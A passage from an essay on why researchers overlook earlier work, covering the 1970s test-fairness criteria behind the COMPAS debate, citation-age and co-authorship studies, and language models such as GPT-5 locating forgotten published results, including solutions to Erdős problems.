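| Linn (1973) | predictive parity | identical |
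| Petersen and Novick (1976), chances of selection and rejection | equalized odds, or separation | identical |
| Petersen and Novick (1976), rates of success and failure | sufficiency | identical |

Petersen and Novick described these criteria in order to reject them. A rule that equalises a measure based on success and selection usually conflicts with the matching rule based on failure and rejection, and they saw no reason to prefer either. They recommended assigning a value to each outcome, including the social value of reducing disadvantage, and choosing the procedure with the highest expected value.

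### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe, estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of it. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the predictions for more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years.

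ProPublica's 2016 article "Machine Bias" concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low-risk.

Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, since about the same share of Black and white defendants with that rating reoffended. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were *calibrated*, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. ProPublica's criterion for judging COMPAS was one of Petersen and Novick's from the 1970s, and Northpointe's was Linn's from the same decade.

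### Why the two sides could both be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica's result follows from Northpointe's if the two groups reoffend at different rates. The proof needs only four quantities, measured separately for each group:

- p is the *base rate*, the share of people who reoffend.
- PPV is the *positive predictive value*, the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
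- FNR is the *false negative rate*, the share of reoffenders rated low risk.
- FPR is the *false positive rate*, the share of people rated high risk among those who do not reoffend.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program rates a share (1 − FNR) of them high risk, so

TP = (1 − FNR) × pN

Because PPV = TP / (TP + FP), the number of false positives is

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing this by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives

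FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, two groups of 1,000 people could each have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
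| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The court could equalise the false positive rates by rating 160 non-reoffenders in the second group high risk instead of 40. But a high-risk rating would then mean a 50% chance of reoffending in the second group and an 80% chance in the first.

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, these base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was larger, mainly because COMPAS had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

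Chouldechova also worked out how such a gap affects prison sentences. If a high-risk rating adds two years, the non-reoffenders in the example serve an extra 0.4 years on average in the first group and 0.1 years in the second, even though the ratings are equally reliable for both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They required scores to be calibrated within each group, and the two groups to have equal average scores among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders.

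Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of non-reoffenders. Calibration makes the sum of all the scores in a group equal to the number of people who reoffend, so

(1 − p)x + py = p

which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The three requirements are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that people without it do too. If the base rates differ, scores can meet all three only if everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The requirements can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that they can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

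### What was already known in the 1970s

The same two exceptions appear in a 1971 paper by Richard Darlington. He restated the competing definitions of fairness as correlations, which made them easy to compare. Let a be the correlation between group and outcome, and v the correlation between test score and outcome. Each definition then requires a particular correlation between group and test score:

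| Definition | Required correlation | With a = 0.2 and v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | a / v | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | a | 0.2 |
| No direct effect of group on score | a × v | 0.1 |
| No correlation at all | 0 | 0 |

Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group. The same algebra shows that Cleary's definition also conflicts with the one that allows group no direct effect on the score. With normally distributed variables, these two definitions correspond to sufficiency and separation respectively, so their conflict is a special case of the 2016 one. Cole noted that the equal opportunity model also satisfies the "no direct effect" condition.

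Thorndike had also seen the conflict, writing in 1971 that fairness based on individual predictions and fairness based on group results "will always be in conflict". In 1976, Petersen and Novick showed that Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's rules generally require different cut-offs. Linn's rule is predictive parity and Cole's is one of the two conditions of equalized odds, so the conflict between them is very close to the disagreement between Northpointe and ProPublica.

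Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Petersen and Novick mistakenly thought equalized odds required equal base rates. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues gave a practical method for achieving equalized odds when base rates differ.

Some psychometricians, who study the theory of testing, continued to work on the subject. In 2008, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts showed in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that a test that measures ability the same way in two groups will generally produce unequal error rates when used for selection. If one group has higher average ability and the same spread, its qualified members are more likely to be selected than the qualified members of the other group.

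The 2016 proofs were still an advance. Darlington's result concerns correlations and becomes a statement about independence only if the variables are normally distributed. Kleinberg and colleagues made no such assumption, and their theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. Their approximate version was also new, and it matters in practice because nobody expects two groups' rates to match exactly. Chouldechova's equation is simple algebra, but it gives the size of the gap, and it applied directly to a score that courts were using.

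Neither 2016 paper discusses the older work on the conflict in much detail. Kleinberg and colleagues review related work on law, data mining and machine learning, but mention none of the papers on testing. Chouldechova notes that calibration is an accepted standard in educational and psychological testing, where people call it freedom from predictive bias, but links equal error rates to the recent work of Hardt's group. Anyone who looked for the testing literature would have found plenty, including *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (1973), the Educational Testing Service's nontechnical guide to four of the rival models. The terms had hardly changed, although searching for "equal opportunity" would not have helped much because the phrase is so common in law and politics.

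Repeating the mathematics took little work, since the main arguments take less than a page. The researchers of 2016 also saw, without the older papers, that mathematics could not determine which criterion to use. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a definition. The researchers missed more of the later history, including what happened when people tried to act on the definitions.

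### Why the first wave of research ended

Hutchinson and Mitchell write that research on quantitative definitions of test fairness seems to have halted right after the 1976 special issue. Researchers had produced many definitions but had not agreed on how to decide which one applied. In a 2001 retrospective that Hutchinson and Mitchell quote, Cole and Michael Zieky wrote that 30 years of research had not produced a clear procedure for avoiding unfairness, and that the profession's views often conflicted with the public's. On this account, the research faded because researchers sought an unambiguous test of fairness and lost touch with what courts, politicians and the public needed.

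Adjusting scores by group also ran into political opposition. In 1981, without public debate, the United States Employment Service began ranking each job applicant only against other members of the same ethnic group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned this practice, known as race-norming. The act also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races on employment tests, which Thorndike's and Cole's rules would often require. The same law applies when machine learning researchers propose separate thresholds for hiring software in the United States.

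Test researchers meanwhile began examining individual questions for bias. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman proposed calling a question unbiased if people of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. A question that fails this condition shows *differential item functioning*. In practice, researchers compare people with the same total score, so they don't have to wait years for college grades or job reviews. Test designers still use the method to find suspicious questions, work out what is wrong with them, and remove them if necessary.

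The word "halted" therefore describes the search for a formula but not fairness research in general. The field's current handbook, *Educational Measurement* (2026), has a chapter on fairness for all test takers. The chapter emphasizes accessibility, which it describes as much more than special arrangements for some students. The profession's standards now cover fairness throughout the design and use of a test, instead of having separate chapters on people with disabilities and people from different linguistic backgrounds.

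### Lessons still unused

Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart to differential item functioning in machine learning, and suggested one. In their version, a test question corresponds to an input of a model, such as a loan applicant's income. Researchers could compare incomes across groups among applicants with the same predicted chance of repayment. Unlike a single fairness score for the whole model, a large difference in incomes would give researchers a place to start looking for a cause, though it would not prove that the model is unfair.

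They also recommend judging both the model and how people use it. Cleary and Darlington asked whether a test was fair, while Thorndike, Cole and Linn asked whether a particular use of it was. Machine learning papers often leave this distinction implicit and check fairness at a default threshold such as 0.5, although the result can change completely if an organisation uses a different threshold.

Another lesson is to state value judgements openly. Darlington suggested that a college should decide how much predicted performance it would give up to admit a member of a disadvantaged group, and state this as a number, k. If k is half a grade point, a minority applicant with a predicted average of 2.5 ranks equally with a majority applicant at 3.0. People can then argue about k directly, whereas a similar judgement is implicit in the choice between separation and sufficiency. Hutchinson and Mitchell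 also suggest exploring compromises between those two criteria, though they repeat Darlington's warning that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

In the testing literature, Thorndike also objected that the discussion so far had treated the outcome that a score predicts as a perfectly relevant and unbiased measure. The same objection applies to COMPAS, because the records show arrests rather than crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones, part of the difference between the 51% and 39% base rates comes from policing. A score can then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate the risk that Black defendants pose.

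These problems also apply to language models used to make decisions about people. Shortlisting job applicants with a language model involves the same kind of yes-or-no decision as selecting them with a 1960s employment test, so the equation for the false positive rate applies unchanged. Open-ended answers are harder to judge because often no later event shows which answer was right. Without such an outcome, researchers cannot calculate Cleary's, Thorndike's, Cole's or Linn's criterion and can only compare how the model treats each group.

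## Why earlier work is missed: citation habits, separate communities and hype

The fairness researchers of 2016 overlooked an older literature that used nearly the same terms. People tend to explain such oversights in one of three ways: researchers read only recent papers, they read only papers from their own community, or their field is growing so fast, amid so much excitement, that hardly anyone looks for earlier work. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, can test parts of each explanation, but only a reader who knows both subjects can judge whether a particular author should have cited a particular paper.

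### How old the references are

The *citation age* of a reference is the number of years between the cited paper and the paper that cites it. If a 2020 paper cites one paper from 2010 and one from 2000, its *mean citation age* is 15 years. Averaging this figure over all the papers a field publishes in a year gives a rough measure of how far back the field's citations go.

Papers in natural language processing devote a smaller share of their references to old work than they used to. Singh and colleagues examined about 71,500 papers and found that roughly 62% of the works they cited came from the preceding five years. The share of references to work at least ten years old peaked at about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% by 2021. But reference lists also grew by 42% over those seven years. At these rates, a paper with 20 references in 2014 would have included six old ones, and its counterpart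 in 2021 would have had 28 references, five of them old. The share of old references therefore fell mainly because papers cited more new work.

The same thing happened across AI. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) examined the references of about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. The table gives the mean citation age, in years, for seven of those fields.

| Field | 2013 | 2022 |
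|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Cryptography and security | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Particle physics | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 |

In the AI fields the fall had nearly stopped by 2020. In several older fields the references got older, as one would expect if researchers draw on the whole of a growing literature. Nguyen and Eger conclude that younger references are a natural response to rapid growth rather than a bias peculiar to NLP researchers. When a field produces many new papers and its methods soon go out of date, most of the relevant work is recent.

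Growth on the scale seen in computational linguistics is clearly enough to make reference lists young, even if people are as willing to look back as they ever were. If a field's output grows at a steady rate g and authors pick references at random from everything published so far, the mean citation age is 1/g. Nguyen and Eger report that submissions to the main computational linguistics conferences rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, which makes g about 0.18 and the expected age about 5.5 years. The actual figure in 2022 was 6.2 years. Nobody picks references at random, though, and slower growth in earlier decades would raise the expected age somewhat.

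*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) followed 20 fields, along with language processing and machine learning, from 1980 to 2023, using a sample of about 1% from each field in a database of 240 million papers. Citations to older work had fallen from their peaks by 12.8% in language processing and 5.5% in machine learning, mostly since 2015. (The abstract describes these as falls in citation age, but the results section describes them as falls in the share of references more than ten years old.) The average for all 20 fields fell by 2.2%, but only after 2019. Because citations to older work also fell in fields such as linguistics and psychology, Wahle's group doubts that the growth of AI fully explains the decline. They suggest that reviewers may favour recent papers, that pressure to publish leads researchers to split their work into many small papers, and that preprints make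 new results available immediately.

To check whether growth explains the trend, they divided each field's citation age by a measure of its size:

adjusted age = mean citation age / log(number of papers + 1)

The decline in language processing was still 10.4%, so they concluded that there is a real bias towards recent work. However, this correction lowers the citation age for a growing field, when it should raise it if growth makes references younger. Suppose a field grows from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, while the work it cites stays ten years old on average. The adjusted age falls by 20%, although citation habits haven't changed.

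Their correlations are more useful, but the sign changes between decades. In computer science between 2010 and 2020, years with more papers had younger references (a correlation of −0.54), as Nguyen and Eger would expect. In the previous decade, references got older as the field grew (a correlation of 0.62). Alex Verstak and colleagues found a similar rise in the age of references in many fields up to 2013 and attributed it to the ease of finding old papers online. Growth therefore doesn't always make references younger, and better search tools can outweigh its effect.

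Both groups agree that references in language processing and machine learning have become much younger. Whatever the reason, this trend doesn't explain several of the known cases of neglect well. Szegedy's and Goodfellow's papers on adversarial examples came out in 2013 and 2014, before most of the shift, when language researchers were citing more old work than ever. Some of the overlooked papers were also new, so a preference for recent work can't explain why they were missed. Biggio's attack was about a year old when Goodfellow's group left it out, and Vig's work on activation patching was two years old when a popular guide credited the technique to somebody else.

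The preference for recent work fits the fairness case better, since the papers on testing were 40 years old and the researchers of 2016 mostly reviewed recent work. Even there, age may not have been the main obstacle, because researchers do cite old literature they already know to be useful. Wahle and colleagues found that the mathematics and linguistics papers cited by language researchers are about 13 years old on average, compared with about four years for engineering papers.

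A comparison of papers from ten leading AI conferences shows little sign that company funding causes earlier work to be missed. Funding could matter in safety research because many safety researchers work at companies, which might be in more of a hurry than universities. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) found that the mean citation age for 2018 to 2022 was 4.79 years for papers with industry funding, 4.92 for papers with other funding and 5.03 for papers with none, a difference of about three months at most. They identified funders from the acknowledgements, so a paper that employees wrote as part of their jobs may count as unfunded, which could hide a larger difference.

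### Measuring how long a paper slept

An average can't show whether readers overlooked a particular paper. For that, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, devised the *beauty coefficient*, which compares a paper's citations with a straight line. The line starts at the number of citations the paper received in the year it came out and ends at its best year. If cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, then

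B = sum of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), from year 0 to the best year

Suppose nobody cites a paper for four years and then ten papers cite it at once.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Gap | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The paper has no citations before the last year, so every gap is divided by 1, and B is 2.5 + 5 + 7.5 = 15. If the ten citations had arrived in year 8 instead, B would be 35. A paper whose citations follow the line scores zero, and one whose citations rise early and then level off can score below zero.

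Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers. The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper on how substances in solution stick to surfaces, which chemists took up around 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, now a standard tool in machine learning, also drew few citations for a century. Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index was little cited until around 2000, when citations rose, partly because of Garfield's own later articles.

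Earlier studies had treated sleeping beauties as rare exceptions, but Ke's group found no gap between them and ordinary papers. The scores form a continuous range, with very many low ones and a few extremely high ones, so anyone counting sleeping beauties has to choose a cut-off. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that a paper can meet one common definition by sleeping for ten years and then receiving only five citations a year.

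They found that for about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. In 1977, for instance, Wayne Zachary published a study of a small social network in an anthropology journal. Few people noticed it for about 30 years. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used his network to test a method for finding communities in graphs, and the network became a standard test case in a field that barely existed when he wrote. This suggests that the people who would find a neglected paper useful often work in another discipline.

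However, the coefficient can detect only papers that people eventually cite. If somebody repeats an old result without mentioning it, the new paper may collect all the citations, and the old one's score stays close to zero. The coefficient therefore can't distinguish the most neglected papers from papers that nobody needed.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the fields of AI safety and AI ethics are. They associate AI safety with problems such as loss of control and catastrophic risk, and AI ethics with present harms such as discrimination. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper.

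*Homophily*, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group, was 83.1% here. It would be about 50% if there were two groups of equal size and people chose their co-authors at random.

The split is less clean than that figure suggests, because 51% of the authors in the network had work that matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also measured what share of ethics researchers can be reached from a safety researcher within five co-author links. It was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. The two groups are further apart than chance would make them, but the difference is not huge.

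Their abstract also reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the corresponding figure in the results is for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. They still lie on 86.4% when the labels are shuffled, because a few prolific people connect much of the network whatever the labels are. Nearly all of the concentration would therefore be there even if safety and ethics were one field, so it is weak evidence that the link between them is especially fragile.

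All of these figures describe co-authorship. People can read and cite the work of strangers, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they did not measure this kind of influence. The study contains no citation data, but Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, cite it as evidence of "citation homophily" and use it to support separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of alignment research.

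Citation links would be better evidence of whether earlier work was neglected. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has used them to map safety research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. It groups papers into clusters by their citations and places strongly connected clusters near each other. A map like this could show, for example, how far work on adversarial images lies from work on spam filters.

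In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model judge how far each of 3,555 papers on safety or ethics engaged with the other field, and it classed 95.4% as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't show whether an omission is deliberate, because they record only how much a paper discusses the other field. A researcher with a new way to attack a chatbot has no particular reason to bring up fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that researchers who share venues without really talking to each other may rediscover each other's concepts. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

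Publishing at different conferences can also keep researchers apart. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 as safety research. Of these, 97.1% appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences, and only 63 papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. The machine learning and language-processing conferences published nearly the same share of all papers in the sample, 97.5%, so this split is not strong evidence that safety research is isolated. Ethics papers were distributed differently from the rest, with 34.2% of them appearing at the ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of the sample.

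These studies mostly measure separation between the wrong communities. Safety researchers overlooked work from computer security, statistics and computational linguistics, and only the last of these is represented at the conferences that Silva and Oduro sampled. The fairness case does involve AI ethics, but there it was the ethics researchers who overlooked earlier work, in educational testing. Conference data also omit the blog and forum posts where much early work on mechanistic interpretability appeared.

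The evidence for the borders that do matter is fairly good. It comes from the cases themselves and from smaller studies, such as Gehrmann's citation counts for reward models and evaluation metrics. In nearly every case, the earlier result was in a literature with its own conferences or journals, which the later authors had little professional reason to follow. There are exceptions. The 2007 workshop on adversarial learning took place at the neural network researchers' own conference. The developers of causal scrubbing knew Geiger's work but forgot to cite it. Chun's group had read the paper that names Smilde as the source of the formula for random data.

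### Large fields, famous papers and hype

A field's size can affect both which papers people cite and how old those papers are. In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans published *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, an analysis of 90 million papers. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist who recognised his own subject in their findings, summarises their argument that as a field grows, new papers are less likely to get a noticeable share of the citations and established works become harder to challenge. Researchers keep citing the same few papers, and progress slows even though more people are working.

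The finding that researchers keep citing the same classics is compatible with references in AI getting younger if the classics are themselves recent. Singh and colleagues found that the most cited language-processing papers of the last decade were also the ones whose own references covered the narrowest range of years, which had not been true in the 1990s. Wahle's group found that citation rankings change a lot from one period to the next, but that the papers at the very top have lately tended to stay there.

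A famous paper that omits earlier work can do a lot of damage, because newcomers often start from such a paper and work backwards through its references. Someone who did this with Szegedy's 2013 paper would have found nothing about spam. Later researchers could reasonably have taken its reference list as a guide to the literature, so one omission could spread to dozens of papers without anybody else being careless. Reading lists for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability had the same effect. The size of the field matters because so many researchers follow these references and none of them can check the whole literature.

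Safety research has grown faster than almost anything else in the field. Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. This means that 59% of all the safety papers they found over six years came out in the last of those years. A student who reads at random within this literature will read mostly very new papers, and will meet older work only if the new papers mention it. (Their definition of safety is narrow and leaves out most work on the reliability of ordinary models, so a broader count would probably show slower growth.)

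The effect of hype, meaning excitement that runs ahead of results, is harder to test than the effect of a field's size. Singh, Wahle, Nguyen and Silva and their co-authors all measured the growth of literatures or the age of references, and a literature can grow without hype. Broader research on how fields grow has not settled the matter either. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* leaves open whether the forces that drive a field's development stay the same over time. Hype may still lead to neglect, because authors hurry to be first, reviewers favour fashionable topics, and a new name attracts more attention than an old one. To show this, a study would need a separate measure of excitement, such as press coverage or investment, and would have to find that authors cite older work less when excitement is high than in equally large but quieter fields.

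The cases give only modest support to hype as an explanation for missed work. The boom in research on adversarial images came after the first papers had left out the spam literature, so it can't have caused that omission, although it may have helped to spread it. Haste is a more plausible explanation in the fairness case, where the mathematical proofs followed ProPublica's article within about a year. But researchers in statistics, genomics and neuroscience repeatedly lost track of where the formula for comparing representations came from, over decades when nobody was particularly excited about it.

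### Vocabulary, relevance and computing power

Some neglect may have more ordinary causes, such as a change of name, which can hide older work from people who search for the new term. This could explain the neglect of earlier work on superposition and contrast-consistent search, but not on adversarial examples or fairness criteria, where the old and new papers had very similar titles. A new name isn't always an obstacle, since Kornblith's group traced their formula back to statisticians and psychologists who had called it something else.

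Neighbouring fields can use very different vocabularies. In Silva and Oduro's data, safety papers mostly describe a problem by naming what the model does, with words such as "attacks" and "jailbreak", while ethics papers name the people affected, with words such as "fairness" and "groups". Only 8.8% of the safety papers used any ethics vocabulary. Shared words can also cause trouble, because they may have several meanings. Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "AI alignment": that a system reliably does the tasks its developers set, that it avoids making social problems worse, or that it has no goals that would lead it to act against humanity. The word "alignment" also appears in "centered kernel alignment", and in image processing it means lining up two pictures, so a search for it returns papers on all of these.

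Old papers may also go uncited because they no longer matter. Nguyen and Eger give the example of text evaluation, where metrics from the early 2000s, such as BLEU and ROUGE, dominated for well over a decade before much better ones replaced them within a few years. At that point, researchers had a good reason to stop citing ROUGE. Wahle's group replies that some knowledge, such as Newton's laws of motion, doesn't go out of date.

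Each is right about a different kind of paper. A particular metric or spam filter goes out of date, but the observation that systems learn to exploit a metric is as useful as ever. The average chance value of the RV coefficient and the conflict between Thorndike's and Cleary's definitions of fairness are mathematical results, so they are still true. Changed relevance may therefore explain much of the fall in citation age but hardly any of the known cases of neglect, partly because nobody would offer an obsolete paper as an example.

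Some results are also published before anybody can use them. Wahle and colleagues mention the LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997, but it became popular only when computers were powerful enough to make it practical. Ke's group found a similar pattern in physics, where the top sleeping beauties belong to a small number of topics, and papers on the same topic have remarkably similar citation histories. Their list includes a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete, which was rarely cited until 1994. Einstein was already famous in 1935, so obscurity can't have been the reason. Sometimes a whole topic seems to be neglected until people have a use for it.

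This explanation fits sparse dictionaries with millions of directions, which would have needed too much computing power in 1996, and reward models for open-ended writing, which need a capable language model. It doesn't fit the fairness criteria, since anyone can work through Cole's examples by hand. A lack of computing power can also explain why a paper was ignored for years, but not why later researchers didn't cite it once they could use its idea. When the LSTM became practical, people used it under its original name and cited the 1997 paper.

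### The cases nobody reports

Most of what is known about these episodes comes from people whose own work or field went uncited (Hutchinson and Mitchell are an exception). Their complaints, like the lists of multiple discoveries, can't establish how common the problem is, and the complaints are also poor evidence about its causes.

People complain about the neglect of older work only if they remember it and care enough to write about it. Computational linguists had plenty of colleagues who would recognise an old idea under a new name. If the researchers who wrote a forgotten paper have retired and nobody else reads it, a rediscovery can pass without comment. The worst cases of neglect are therefore the least likely to come to light, and the true number of cases could be much higher than the known number.

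Researchers also often find and credit work from other fields, usually without anyone remarking on it. Christiano's group credited Bradley and Terry, and Elhage's group cited Olshausen and Field from the start. This is a problem for the theory that separate communities cause neglect. Nearly all the known failures involved work from another field, but so did these successes. Without knowing how many of each there are, one can't say how likely researchers are to miss earlier work from another field.

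Fame also affects which cases of neglect become known, because a neglected author has much more reason to object when the later paper is celebrated than when nobody reads either paper. The main complaints about overlooked work in adversarial examples and mechanistic interpretability came after those subjects had become fashionable. Even if researchers in quiet fields overlooked just as much earlier work, known cases would still come disproportionately from fashionable topics, and hype would look like the cause.

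None of the studies of citation age, co-authorship or venues counts rediscoveries. The nearest thing to a base rate comes from medicine. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty, a neglected paper that people later find. At that rate, 100,000 little-cited papers would still include about 100 sleeping beauties. But the estimate depends on how one defines a sleeping beauty, and it leaves out rediscoveries in which the old paper never gets any credit.

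Counting rediscoveries would be slow but not very difficult. One could draw 200 safety papers at random, give each to specialists in two or three neighbouring fields, and ask whether an earlier paper contains the main result and whether the safety paper cites it. If the specialists found an uncited forerunner for ten of the papers, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a margin of error from roughly 3% to 9%. The same exercise would show how often researchers had found and credited the earlier work, which can't be worked out from complaints. The specialists would still have to decide what counts as the same result, and competent people can disagree about that for a long time, as the argument over superposition and entanglement showed.

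## AI systems as readers of old literature and as a new source of rediscovery

Few research groups could ask specialists from several fields to check every new paper for earlier work with the same ideas. Language models make part of this checking practical, because their training text comes from almost every field and they can often recognise an idea under another name. However, they can also repeat a published idea without citing its source.

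### Searching by words, by references and by meaning

Researchers usually look for earlier work by searching for keywords or following references from one paper to the next. A keyword search finds only papers that use the searcher's terms, and following references won't lead from one field to another if the two don't cite each other.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CiteSee*, quote an estimate that about 21% of the papers researchers discover come from references in the text of other papers. The five researchers they interviewed worried most about overlooking an important paper, even one with few citations overall. CiteSee, their reading tool, therefore highlights references that also appear in other papers the user has read recently. This helps within a field, but someone reading about adversarial images in 2014 would probably never have seen a paper on spam highlighted, because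 the main papers on adversarial images didn't cite any.

*Semantic search*, or search by meaning, does not require shared words:

1. A language model turns each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. The same model turns the query into a list of numbers.
3. The system ranks the papers by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way.

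Suppose the embedding has three numbers, for "deceiving a classifier", "images" and "email". (The numbers in a real embedding don't have such clear meanings.) A query about fooling image classifiers might be (0.8, 0.6, 0), a paper on evading spam filters (0.8, 0, 0.6), and a paper on image compression (0, 1, 0). The spam paper scores 0.64 and the compression paper 0.60, so the search ranks the relevant paper only slightly above the irrelevant one. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis, 2026) describes a system called SemRank that addresses this weakness by also matching specific scientific concepts, which a language model identifies in each paper and in the query.

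A search *agent* goes further by planning searches, running them and deciding what to do next. LITERAS, another system in the survey, has four agents. The first turns a question into search strings for PubMed, a database of medical papers. The second runs the searches and removes duplicates, the third filters and ranks the results, and the fourth starts another round if too few articles pass the filter. If the underlying model has learned another field's term for an idea, an agent can include that term in the search strings and find papers that a search in the user's own vocabulary would miss.

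Some of these tools favour papers that are already easy to find. LITERAS counts recency in an article's favour, and RefAI ranks papers partly by their citations and their journal's impact. A forgotten paper from 1973 would do badly on all three criteria.

In August 2025, GPT-5 linked a theorem to a paper from 2000 that used different vocabulary, as Nikita Zhivotovskiy describes in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). He and his colleagues had proved that a limited number of points can stand in for a whole convex shape, in the sense that for every point of the shape, one of the chosen points has coordinates at least 1/32 as large. They called such a set of points a "ratio cover". When given the theorem's statement, GPT-5 replied that researchers who study optimisation with several goals call nearly the same thing an "approximate Pareto set", and it named the older paper.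 The paper seemed so unrelated at first that a reader could have taken the link for a fabrication. After working through its proof, the group extended their own theorem to the finer covers that those researchers use.

### Lost solutions to Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems scattered across his papers. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which listed 1,105 at the end of October 2025, 685 of them as "open". As The Decoder reported, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

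That month, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of problem 339, and it found a published solution on the first attempt. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave at OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem marked open. It found published solutions to ten of them and partial results on about ten more.

Sellke's announcement described the problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post. The claim of novelty came from him; Sawhney and Sellke had asked for references, and GPT-5 supplied them. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough'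 Is a Sobering Reality Check*, therefore misplaced the blame in writing that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own.

The searches were impressive because the solutions were hard to find. Problem 515 is whether, for certain functions f, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper had proved a more general result about integrals of e^(−F), for a broad class of functions F. Setting F = λ log|f| turns e^(−F) into |f|^(−λ). But the paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, so a keyword search had little to match. The solution to Problem 1043 was even harder to find. It is a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, which even the standard review of that paper does not mention, and most of the work behind the remark is in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 translated and explained the German proofs.

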